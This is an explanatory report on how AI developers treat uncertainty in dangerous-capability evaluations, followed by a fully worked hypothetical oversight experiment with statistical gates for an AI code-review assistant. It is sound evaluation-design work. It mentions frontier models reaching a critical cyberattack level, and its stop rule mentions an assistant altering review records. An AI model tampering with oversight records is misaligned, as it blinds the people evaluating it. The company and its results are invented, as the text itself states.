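OpenAI had faced a clearer case of doubt that summer. Astra, later released as GPT-6 Astra, did so well in early tests that the company could not rule out a "Critical" ability to carry out cyberattacks, the highest level in its framework. OpenAI tightened security before it knew whether the model had reached that level. On 1 September, its *Path to Astra* reported that further evaluations had put the model at the Critical level. With the right tools, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding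 each step. Waiting for proof would have left a dangerous model under weaker controls in the meantime.

### What the companies' policies say about uncertainty

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, in the version that applied to Claude Opus 4, allowed release under the older protections only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. That put the burden of proof on the company, but the phrase doesn't specify a numerical margin.

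Version 3.4, in force since July 2026, is looser in form. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) asks developers for a "strong argument" that their models will not make catastrophic harm significantly more likely, but it gives no sample sizes, error rates or statistical rule for unclear results. It says that Anthropic cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Making the strong argument is a recommendation for the whole industry, and Anthropic does not promise to follow it alone. Anthropic does promise to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections against biological weapons, so the provisional step of 2025 is now standing policy.

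A few thresholds contain numbers. One concerns AI that automates AI research, and Anthropic would consider it crossed if, among other conditions, progress ran at twice the fastest sustained rate seen without much help from AI. But the policy doesn't say how precisely anyone must measure that rate, and it relies on people's judgment rather than a statistical rule. The chief executive and a designated safety officer approve each risk report, and outside experts must review some of them.

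OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the dangerous capabilities that the company tracks and the safeguards they require, but it appears to contain no sample sizes, error rates or statistical rule for unclear results. By August 2026, OpenAI was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. Hugging Face is a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI's handling of Astra shows that it can treat doubt as a reason to act, but it could drop that practice more easily than a written rule.

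OpenAI has since proposed something closer to a rule for the training stage. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published the day the company confirmed the end of GPT-6.1 Astra, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any of their most advanced runs of reinforcement learning, a form of trial-and-error training. Ideally, these documents would be safety cases, which are full arguments from evidence like those used in aviation, though OpenAI describes this as an aspiration.

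METR, an organisation that tests AI models, provides a more explicit rule for doubt in its template for developers, *AI Safety Framework for Pre-Frontier AI*. Developers must add protections or halt whenever they lack "reasonably strong evidence" that a model is below a dangerous level, with a safety margin included. An outside organisation helps make the final decision. If a developer cannot confirm within four weeks that its security matches the model's capabilities, it must stop further development. The template sets these rules in advance but leaves the numerical limits blank.

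### What each default costs

Treating doubt as danger is disruptive when the response is to stop work completely. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* acknowledges that stricter requirements are slowing its releases. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20%. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* reports that in August the company had also paused its largest reinforcement learning run, with no date for restarting it.

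Anthropic also argues that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses influence and the chance to do safety research on the strongest models. These losses would be real, but the argument is also convenient for a company that wants to release its product, and every developer can make it about the others. OpenAI's framework has a related clause, quoted by Fortune (2025), under which the company "may adjust" its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Stating this in advance is better than inventing it afterwards, but the clause makes OpenAI's safety margin depend partly on its least careful competitor.

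If a company treats a model as safe while its safety is in doubt, any harm comes after the day of release and falls mostly on other people, who had no say in the decision. That harm may be irreversible, whereas a company can remove an unnecessary filter within days, so protections that take little effort are usually worth adding while the doubt lasts. A full stop needs more thought, and a company can make one less likely by preparing an intermediate response, as Anthropic did with ASL-3.

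### Thresholds that move as models approach

A gate that fires on doubt will fire more often as models improve, which creates pressure to change it. Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research, but added that confidently ruling this out was becoming harder and required more subjective assessments than it would like. Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy that contained the threshold.

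The policy's own record of changes shows several moves away from fixed limits:

| Date | Change | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Dropped tests specified in advance | They may miss new risks or be too cautious |
| October 2024 | Dropped a sixfold buffer between tested models and the threshold | The science could not support a precise figure |
| May 2025 | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 must stop | Few employees could steal a model, and misuse by many users is the main risk |
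| July 2026 | Clarified that faster AI research does not cross the threshold if overall progress is steady or slowing | The threshold is meant to capture runaway acceleration |

Each reason is plausible. A fixed test can become useless, as the duplicate-lines task did once both new models passed 20%, and Anthropic deserves credit for publishing the changes. But the people making these changes know how their models are performing, and most of the changes make a gate easier to pass. The May 2025 change took effect eight days before the release of Claude Opus 4, the first model to need ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* accused the company of weakening its promises around that release. The blogger thezvi argues in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the 2026 rewrite broke promises people had relied on when making important decisions.

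If a company loosens a threshold after testing a model, people may suspect that it did so to get the result it wanted, just as they may when a clinical trial's researchers choose a new main outcome after the results are known. The company can reduce this suspicion by applying the looser threshold only to models it has not yet tested.

### A stricter alpha can weaken a safety gate

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* sets an alpha of 0.005 for novel causal claims, citing a 2018 proposal by Benjamin and colleagues. The guidelines cover trials of how AI affects human performance. They respond to the failure of many published findings, in psychology and elsewhere, to hold up when other researchers repeated the work.

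The case for a lower alpha is strongest when most new ideas are wrong. If one in ten tested effects is real and studies have 80% power, about 36% of positive findings are false at an alpha of 5%, compared with about 5% at an alpha of 0.5%. Keeping 80% power at the lower alpha takes roughly 70% more data, which is worth collecting before a company claims that its assistant helps engineers.

But in some of these trials, the effect being tested for is itself dangerous. Active Site's trial with biology novices used a one-sided alpha of 5%. With an alpha of 0.5%, its planned power of 90% would have fallen to about 65%, so the trial would have missed the large effect it was designed to detect about a third of the time.

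The same thing happens with a gate that treats a model as safe until shown otherwise. Claude Opus 4 succeeded in 15 of 46 attempts at the duplicate-lines task. A model at exactly the 20% limit would do at least that well about 3% of the time, so the result counts as showing danger at an alpha of 5% but not at 0.5%. With 29 attempts, the stricter alpha raises the number of successes needed to stop from 10 to 13. The chance of stopping a model with a true success rate of 30% then falls from 36% to about 7%.

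A lower alpha has the opposite effect on a gate that assumes danger. There, alpha limits the chance of passing an unsafe model, and with 29 attempts only a model with no successes could proceed. An alpha of 0.005 is therefore hard to interpret unless the team has said which mistake it limits.

The guidelines set a standard for what researchers may claim, and they favour reporting effect sizes and grades of evidence over a simple yes or no. A company can accept that standard for its publications and still act on weaker evidence. In the earlier example, engineers missed nine serious flaws with the assistant and two without it, which fired a harm gate set at 5%. A gate set at 0.5% would have fired only if all 11 flaws had been missed with the assistant. If the assistant really quadrupled the rate of serious flaws, a total of 11 flaws would fire the 5% gate about 62% of the time and the 0.5%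 gate about 9% of the time.

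## A staged oversight experiment planned from start to finish

METR's template leaves its numerical limits blank, and the AI companies' own policies contain few numbers, so a team that runs an oversight experiment has to set its own limits. The plan below covers stage one at the software company, where engineers look for planted flaws in AI-written code with or without the assistant. The company and its results are invented, but a real team could use the same arithmetic.

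Stage two would let engineers use the assistant on 2% of the code the company ships. The company will start this stage only if engineers with the assistant catch more flaws, almost never approve the most dangerous ones, and don't reject sound code much more often. Each condition has its own pass gate.

### What each engineer reviews

The company randomly assigns each engineer to work with or without the assistant. If it randomly assigned individual code changes instead, engineers could learn from the assistant's warnings and apply what they learned to changes they review without it.

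Each engineer receives 23 changes in random order. Ten contain an ordinary flaw, ten contain no planted flaw, and three contain a critical flaw, a blatant danger such as a command that deletes customer records. Engineers working alone reject nearly all changes with critical flaws, but they may look less carefully once they have an assistant to rely on.

The experiment includes clean changes because an assistant that objects to everything would otherwise get a perfect score. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research* (2026) describes a similar test with 65 planted defects and 69 clean changes. The AI models each caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached their review, and rejected between 0 and 40 of the clean changes. The three GPT models caught the most defects and also rejected the most clean code. Most of the objections to clean code identified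 real weaknesses, so the company should have two senior engineers check its clean changes before the experiment.

A rejection counts as a catch only if the engineer names the planted flaw. In the astrophysics pipeline, one reviewer rejected 46 defects, but only 44 for the right reason.

The company also needs many different flaws. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, compared AI code-review pipelines on eight pieces of code, with three runs on each. One pipeline found the planted defect in 22 of 24 runs and another found it in 14, which gives a p-value of 0.017 if the runs are treated as independent. But the runs were not independent, because the three runs on the same code usually all succeeded or all failed. When Kwon treated the eight pieces of code as the units, the p-value rose to 0.0625.

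The company therefore plants a different flaw in every ordinary change and gives each change to exactly one engineer in each group. A computer assigns the changes before anyone starts, because managers might give harder code to engineers who have the assistant. Medical trials that randomise whole hospitals or clinics have a similar problem when staff choose patients after learning which treatment their hospital will give. According to Hemming, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Interim data monitoring in cluster randomised trials*, reviews suggest that 20% to 40% of such trials may have this bias.

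### How many engineers

The detection gate should have 90% power to detect a rise in the catch rate from 60% to 70%, with a two-sided alpha of 5%. Naqvi, Divvi and colleagues (2026), in *Sample size determination across study designs in health professions education research*, give the usual formula for comparing two proportions:

$$n = \frac{(1.960 + 1.282)^2 \times (0.6 \times 0.4 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.7 - 0.6)^2} \approx 473$$

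The company needs 473 flaws per group if every review is independent. A version of the formula that pools the two catch rates gives 477, so the choice of formula hardly matters.

The reviews are not independent, because some engineers are better than others. With ten flaws per engineer and a correlation of 0.05 between one engineer's results, the correction used earlier for repeated AI runs multiplies the sample by $1 + 9 \times 0.05 = 1.45$, which gives 686 flaws per group. Three looks with O'Brien and Fleming's boundary add about 1.6%, bringing the total to 697 flaws per group, or 70 engineers with ten flaws each. The looks add so few flaws because the early thresholds are strict. In *Approaches to analyzing binary data for large-scale A/B testing*, adding one such look raises a planned sample of 500 to as little as 502.

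The correlation within groups affects the number of engineers needed much more than the interim looks do. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* reports that most correlations within teaching groups lie between 0 and 0.20, but nobody knows in advance what the correlation will be among the company's engineers. The table gives the number of engineers needed per group.

| Ordinary flaws per engineer | Correlation 0.05 | Correlation 0.20 |
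|---|---|---|
| 5 | 116 | 173 |
| 10 | 70 | 135 |
| 20 | 47 | 116 |
| 40 | 36 | 106 |

At the higher correlation, giving each engineer more work only slightly reduces the number of engineers needed. Ten flaws per engineer is a reasonable compromise, since an engineer can probably finish 23 changes within a few days.

The company recruits 72 engineers per group, which divides evenly into three batches of 24 and leaves a small reserve for dropouts. With all 72 in each group, power is about 91% if the correlation is 0.05, 82% if it is 0.10 and 65% if it is 0.20.

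Naqvi and colleagues recommend planning for the smallest difference that would matter, and the company had decided that the assistant was worth its cost if it added five points. Detecting a five-point improvement would take about 290 engineers per group. The company doesn't have that many, so it plans to detect a ten-point improvement and accepts that it may miss a smaller one that would still be worth having.

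### Three looks at the catch rate

The company compares the groups after 24, 48 and 72 engineers in each group have finished. *Introduction to rpact* (Wassmer and Pahlke, 2023), a course on a software package for such designs, lists the thresholds for three equally spaced looks. The last column of the table gives the chance that an assistant with a ten-point benefit will have passed by each look.

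| Engineers per group | z needed | A useless assistant has passed | A ten-point assistant has passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | 3.471 | 0.03% | 6% |
| 48 | 2.454 | 0.7% | 60% |
| 72 | 2.004 | 2.5% | 91% |

Each batch consists of new engineers, so the batches are independent and the information fraction is the share of engineers who have finished. The company could instead start all the engineers at once and look at the results after each has done a few reviews. *The need to balance merits and limitations from different disciplines* notes that O'Brien and Fleming's boundary controls false positives in that case too. But most of the information would then arrive early, as it does when a team runs every task once before repeating any.

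The analyst calculates z from the engineers' individual catch rates instead of the pooled reviews. If engineers differ more than expected, their rates spread out and z falls, which corrects for a wrong guess about the correlation. Hemming and colleagues advise small-sample corrections when a trial has fewer than about 40 clusters (here, engineers). The company already has 48 across both groups at its first look.

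A non-binding futility gate pauses the experiment if z is below zero at either of the first two looks, which means that engineers with the assistant are behind. This would pause about 62% of experiments on a useless assistant and 3% of experiments on one with a ten-point benefit. If the company always stopped after such a pause, power would fall by about one percentage point, to 90%. In Wassmer and Pahlke's example, which has a weaker design, the same rule at a single early look stops half the trials of a useless treatment and 5.6% of the trials of a useful one. As in the earlier futility gate plan, graders first score all finished reviews, and the analyst then recalculates z once.

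Before the first comparison, the statistician estimates the correlation from the first 48 engineers without knowing who had the assistant. If the estimate is above 0.10, the company recruits 90 engineers per group instead of 72, which restores about 90% power at a correlation of 0.10. The comparisons then take place at 24, 57 and 90 engineers per group, with thresholds of 3.88, 2.52 and 2.00.

That check is fairly crude. With 48 engineers, the standard error of the estimated correlation is about 0.03, so an estimate of 0.05 is compatible with anything from 0 to 0.11. A real ten-point difference between the groups would also add about 0.01 to the estimate. Hemming and colleagues warn that, with such uncertainty, recalculating the sample size at all can be questionable. The company therefore allows only two sample sizes instead of adjusting the size whenever the estimate changes. The FDA's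 draft E20 guideline also calls for a minimum and maximum size in the plan.

### How many critical flaws with no approvals

For critical flaws, the company assumes the assistant is unsafe until the data show otherwise. It sets a margin of 2%, so the gate passes only if the company can reject the hypothesis that engineers with the assistant approve 2% or more of the critical flaws they see. If one change in 500 has a critical flaw, a 2% approval rate would let through one flawed change in every 25,000 changes.

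If the true rate is 2%, the chance of no approvals in $n$ independent cases is $0.98^n$. The smallest $n$ that brings this to 5% or below is

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.98} \approx 148.3, \text{ rounded up to } 149$$

A stricter margin requires many more cases. It takes 299 cases with no approvals to rule out a rate of 1%, and 2,995 to rule out 0.1%.

With 149 cases, the possible results are:

| Critical flaws approved | Chance of a result at least this extreme if the true rate is 2% | Reading |
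|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.9% | The rate is below the margin |
| 1 | 20% (one or none) | Indeterminate |
| 2 to 5 | More than 5% in either direction | Indeterminate |
| 6 | 8% (six or more) | Indeterminate |
| 7 or more | 3.1% or less | The rate is too high |

Because the middle zone is wide, the gate will often reject a good assistant. If engineers approve one critical flaw in 200, a quarter of the allowed rate, they have only a 47% chance of getting through 149 cases without approving one.

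### Adding cases after one failure

Suppose the company runs this simple version and engineers approve one flaw in 149 cases. Somebody then points out that one approval in 236 cases would be enough to pass, because at a true rate of 2% the chance of one or none is 4.9%. The company would need only 87 more cases with no approvals.

This is wrong, because the company would have stopped at 149 if there had been no approvals. An unsafe assistant now has two ways to pass:

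$$\underbrace{0.049}_{\text{none in 149}} + \underbrace{0.150}_{\text{one in 149}} \times \underbrace{0.172}_{\text{none in the next 87}} \approx 0.075$$

The chance of a false pass at a true rate of 2% is therefore 7.5%, compared with the 5% the company intended. The first 149 cases alone account for almost all of that 5%, so the company would need another 265 cases with no approvals, instead of 87, to stay within the limit.

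A planned extension costs far less, because the company can save some of its alpha for it. It could start with 180 cases and pass the gate if there are no approvals. After exactly one approval, it would run 70 more cases and pass only if engineers rejected all of them. The chance of a false pass is then

$$0.0263 + 0.0968 \times 0.2431 \approx 0.0499$$

For 31 more cases at the start, the company gets a much better chance of passing a good assistant:

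| True approval rate | Passes with 149 cases and no extension | Passes with 180 cases and a planned extension of 70 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 98% |
| 0.2% | 74% | 92% |
| 0.5% | 47% | 66% |
| 1% | 22% | 31% |
| 2% | 4.9% | 5.0% |

These figures assume that cases are independent. None of the 178 claims checked from Kwon's pipelines was false, but Kwon declined to state an upper limit on the error rate because the usual calculation also assumes independence. The company can't rely on that assumption either, because only 72 of its engineers have the assistant and one careless engineer could approve several critical flaws.

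Three critical flaws for each of the 72 engineers make 216 cases. With a correlation of 0.05 between cases from the same engineer, these are equivalent to about 196 independent cases. A fourth flaw for each engineer would make 288 cases, equivalent to about 250 independent ones. The company can therefore use three flaws per engineer in the main test and reserve the fourth for the extension.

If engineers' personal approval rates follow a beta distribution, the chance of a false pass under this rule is about 3.3% at a correlation of 0.05 and 5.8% at 0.20, which is slightly over the limit. An assistant with a true approval rate of 0.2% would pass about 88% of the time. Nine or more approvals among the first 216 would show that the rate is too high.

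The other group also reviews critical flaws, although its results do not count towards this gate. This gives both groups the same workload and shows the company how engineers perform without the assistant. If they approve 5% of critical flaws, either the flaws are harder to spot than the company thought or its engineers are worse at spotting them.

### Three gates in a row

At the third gate, after all 72 engineers per group have finished, the company compares how often each group rejected clean changes. The gate passes if a one-sided test at the 5% level rules out an increase of six percentage points or more. If both groups reject 10% of clean changes and the correlation is again 0.05, the test has about 93% power.

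A good assistant has to pass all three gates. If each gate has 90% power and the results are independent, the chance of that is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

The company would turn away a good assistant 27% of the time. Its actual figures of 90%, 88% and 93% give almost the same rate, about 26%.

The gates are probably not independent. If the group with the assistant happens to include some unusually strict engineers, it will catch more flaws but also reject more clean code, which helps at one gate and hurts at another. This could lower the probability of passing all three gates to as little as 70%. If the same luck helped at every gate, the probability could be as high as 90%.

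For a good assistant to pass all three independent gates 90% of the time, each gate would need about 96.5% power. The detection gate would then need 95 engineers per group instead of 70.

A cheaper option is to allow one complete repeat with new flaws and new engineers. A good assistant would then pass at least once about 93% of the time, but one that fails on a single condition would have up to a 10% chance of passing, unless the company used half the alpha for each attempt. Our hypothetical company allows no repeat with the same version, because the assistant is a convenience and its supplier will soon have a new version.

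### The second look: z = 2.46

When 48 engineers per group have finished, those with the assistant have caught 327 of 480 ordinary flaws (68.1%) and those without it have caught 283 (59.0%). The difference is 9.2 percentage points, with a standard error of 3.7. The correlation within engineers is 0.05, as expected. The z statistic is 2.461, just above the threshold of 2.454.

The detection gate passes. With one catch fewer in the assistant's group, z would have been 2.40 and the gate would have stayed closed until the last look. Several other plans would also have given a different answer:

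| What the plan could have specified | z | Threshold | Result at this look |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and Fleming's boundary (the company's plan) | 2.46 | 2.45 | Pass |
| O'Brien-Fleming-type spending function | 2.46 | 2.51 | Continue |
| Pocock's boundary | 2.46 | 2.29 | Pass |
| Haybittle-Peto rule | 2.46 | 3.00 | Continue |
| The company's boundary with a t-test | 2.46 | 2.50 | Continue |

The spending function is a particularly confusing alternative because people often call it "O'Brien-Fleming" too. Anderson and colleagues note that regulators often prefer it for late-stage trials. The company's protocol has to list the three numbers, because the term "O'Brien-Fleming boundaries" alone would leave this result open to argument.

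A different correlation could also have changed the result. With the same catches and a correlation of 0.06, z would have been 2.39. If the analyst had ignored the correlation, z would have been 2.96 and the result would not have seemed close.

The 95% interval for the improvement runs from about 2 to 16 points, so the assistant probably helps, but the company still can't tell whether it adds the five points needed to justify its cost. Correcting for the earlier look barely changes these figures, because the first threshold was so high that almost no experiment would have stopped there. The correction can be much larger with a flatter boundary. In a small worked example from Wassmer and Pahlke that stops at the third of four looks, it reduces the estimated difference from 39 points to 32.

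The detection gate has passed early, but the experiment can't end yet. So far, only 48 engineers with the assistant have reviewed critical flaws, giving 144 reviews, equivalent to about 131 independent ones. Even if none of them approved a flaw, that is too few to rule out an approval rate of 2%. The clean-code gate also needs the full groups, so the last 24 engineers per group start as planned.

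Their results could weaken the difference. If the current trend continues, there is about a 4% chance that the final z will fall below 2.004. The pass would still stand, because the plan allowed the gate to open at this look and the false-positive rate already includes that possibility. The company would report both figures, and the head of engineering could still decide not to go ahead. The committee's written decision is:

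> At the second look, with 48 engineers per group, z was 2.461 against a threshold of 2.454, so the detection gate has passed. Both groups will continue to 72 engineers because the other two gates require the data. Stage two stays closed. The engineers should hear only that the experiment is continuing.

### One critical flaw approved

By the time all 72 engineers have finished, the clean-code gate has passed. But one engineer with the assistant has approved a change that prints customer passwords in a public log, which makes the count one in 216.

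The result is indeterminate, an outcome the company planned for. The observed rate of 0.5% is well below the 2% margin, but it doesn't establish a pass because an assistant with a true rate just above 2% could easily produce the same result. The count is also far short of the nine approvals that would show the rate to be too high.

The approval counts even if the engineer was tired or the flaw was unusually well hidden, though someone will probably argue otherwise. The company planted and classified the flaw before the experiment, so its severity is not open to debate. The protocol excludes a case only for technical faults that it lists, such as the assistant being offline, and the person who checks for those faults doesn't know whether the engineer approved the change. Tiredness is not grounds for exclusion because tired engineers will review real code too.

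The team should still find out what happened. If the assistant had commented that the log was safe, the supplier might be able to fix the assistant. But a corrected assistant is a new version, and its results would belong to a new experiment.

The committee writes:

> The 72 engineers with the assistant approved one of 216 critical flaws, so the critical-flaw gate has not yet passed. Each of them will now review one reserve case, mixed with ordinary work, using the same model version. If they reject all 72 cases, the gate passes. If they approve any, the gate is missed and no further cases will count. Stage two stays closed until the result is in.

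The engineers shouldn't know that a colleague's mistake prompted the extra work, or they will look harder than usual for critical flaws. Mixing each reserve case with several ordinary changes helps hide it.

If engineers reject all 72, the company can open stage two, and should report one approval in 288 cases along with the rule that produced the extension. If they approve one more, the total will be two in 288, or 0.7%, but the true rate could still be above 2%. The company would then have to start again with new flaws, and preferably a better assistant, rather than run a third round, which would add another chance to pass.

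### The protocol on one page

E-MOTIVE tested a treatment for heavy bleeding after birth in 80 health facilities. In their plan for the trial, Hemming and colleagues include a table of what the analysts will examine at each look and why. They also point out that monitoring is useful only if someone can act on the result, so the company's table gives an action and an owner for every gate.

The data-quality gate comes first because a scoring error can create or hide a difference. Kwon found that the original human scorer had counted six claims in four runs whose answers were empty. Kwon then tested a new scorer on 12 made-up claims, and it rejected all of them. The company tests its graders in a similar way, by including some reviews with known answers.

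A small company can fill the roles with a few people. The statistician works outside the project and holds the group labels. The statistician and two senior engineers from other teams form the monitoring committee. The head of engineering may open stage two only if every gate has been passed, and may still refuse to open it then.

| Gate or change | Rule fixed before the first review | Action | Owner |
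|---|---|---|---|
| Data quality | Before each look: at least 95% of reviews complete in each group, graders agree on at least 90% of a double-scored sample and score the known answers correctly, one model version throughout | If not, pause and repair before comparing the groups | Lead grader; statistician checks completeness by group |
| Immediate stop | A planted flaw reaches the live product, or the assistant alters a review record | Stop the same day; restart only with written approval | Anyone may stop; committee approves a restart |
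| Detection | z of at least 3.471, 2.454 or 2.004 after 24, 48 or 72 engineers per group | Record the pass and continue to 72; a miss at the last look keeps stage two closed | Statistician calculates; committee confirms |
| Futility (non-binding) | z below 0 at the first or second look | Pause, score all finished reviews, recalculate once; stop if still below 0 | Committee; any override needs a written reason |
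| Critical flaws | 216 cases with the assistant: 0 approved passes, 1 leads to the extension, 2 to 8 is indeterminate, 9 or more shows the rate is too high | Extension: 72 reserve cases, all of which must be rejected; every other result above 0 keeps stage two closed | Committee |
| Clean code | After 72 engineers per group, the upper limit of the one-sided 95% interval for extra rejections is below 6 points | Pass; otherwise stage two stays closed | Statistician calculates; committee confirms |
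| Opening stage two | Detection, critical-flaw and clean-code gates have all passed | Use the assistant on up to 2% of shipped code, with a new harm gate | Head of engineering |
| Change in sample size | Estimated correlation above 0.10 before the first comparison, without group labels | Increase to 90 engineers per group, never decrease; the critical-flaw gate still uses the first 72 | Statistician |
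| Change of model version | The supplier replaces or withdraws the model | Stop assigning work; report the results so far; start a new experiment with the new version | Project lead |
| Change of outcome, margin or threshold | Allowed only before anyone has compared the groups | Record the date, the reason and what each person knew; after a comparison, save the change for the next experiment | Committee |
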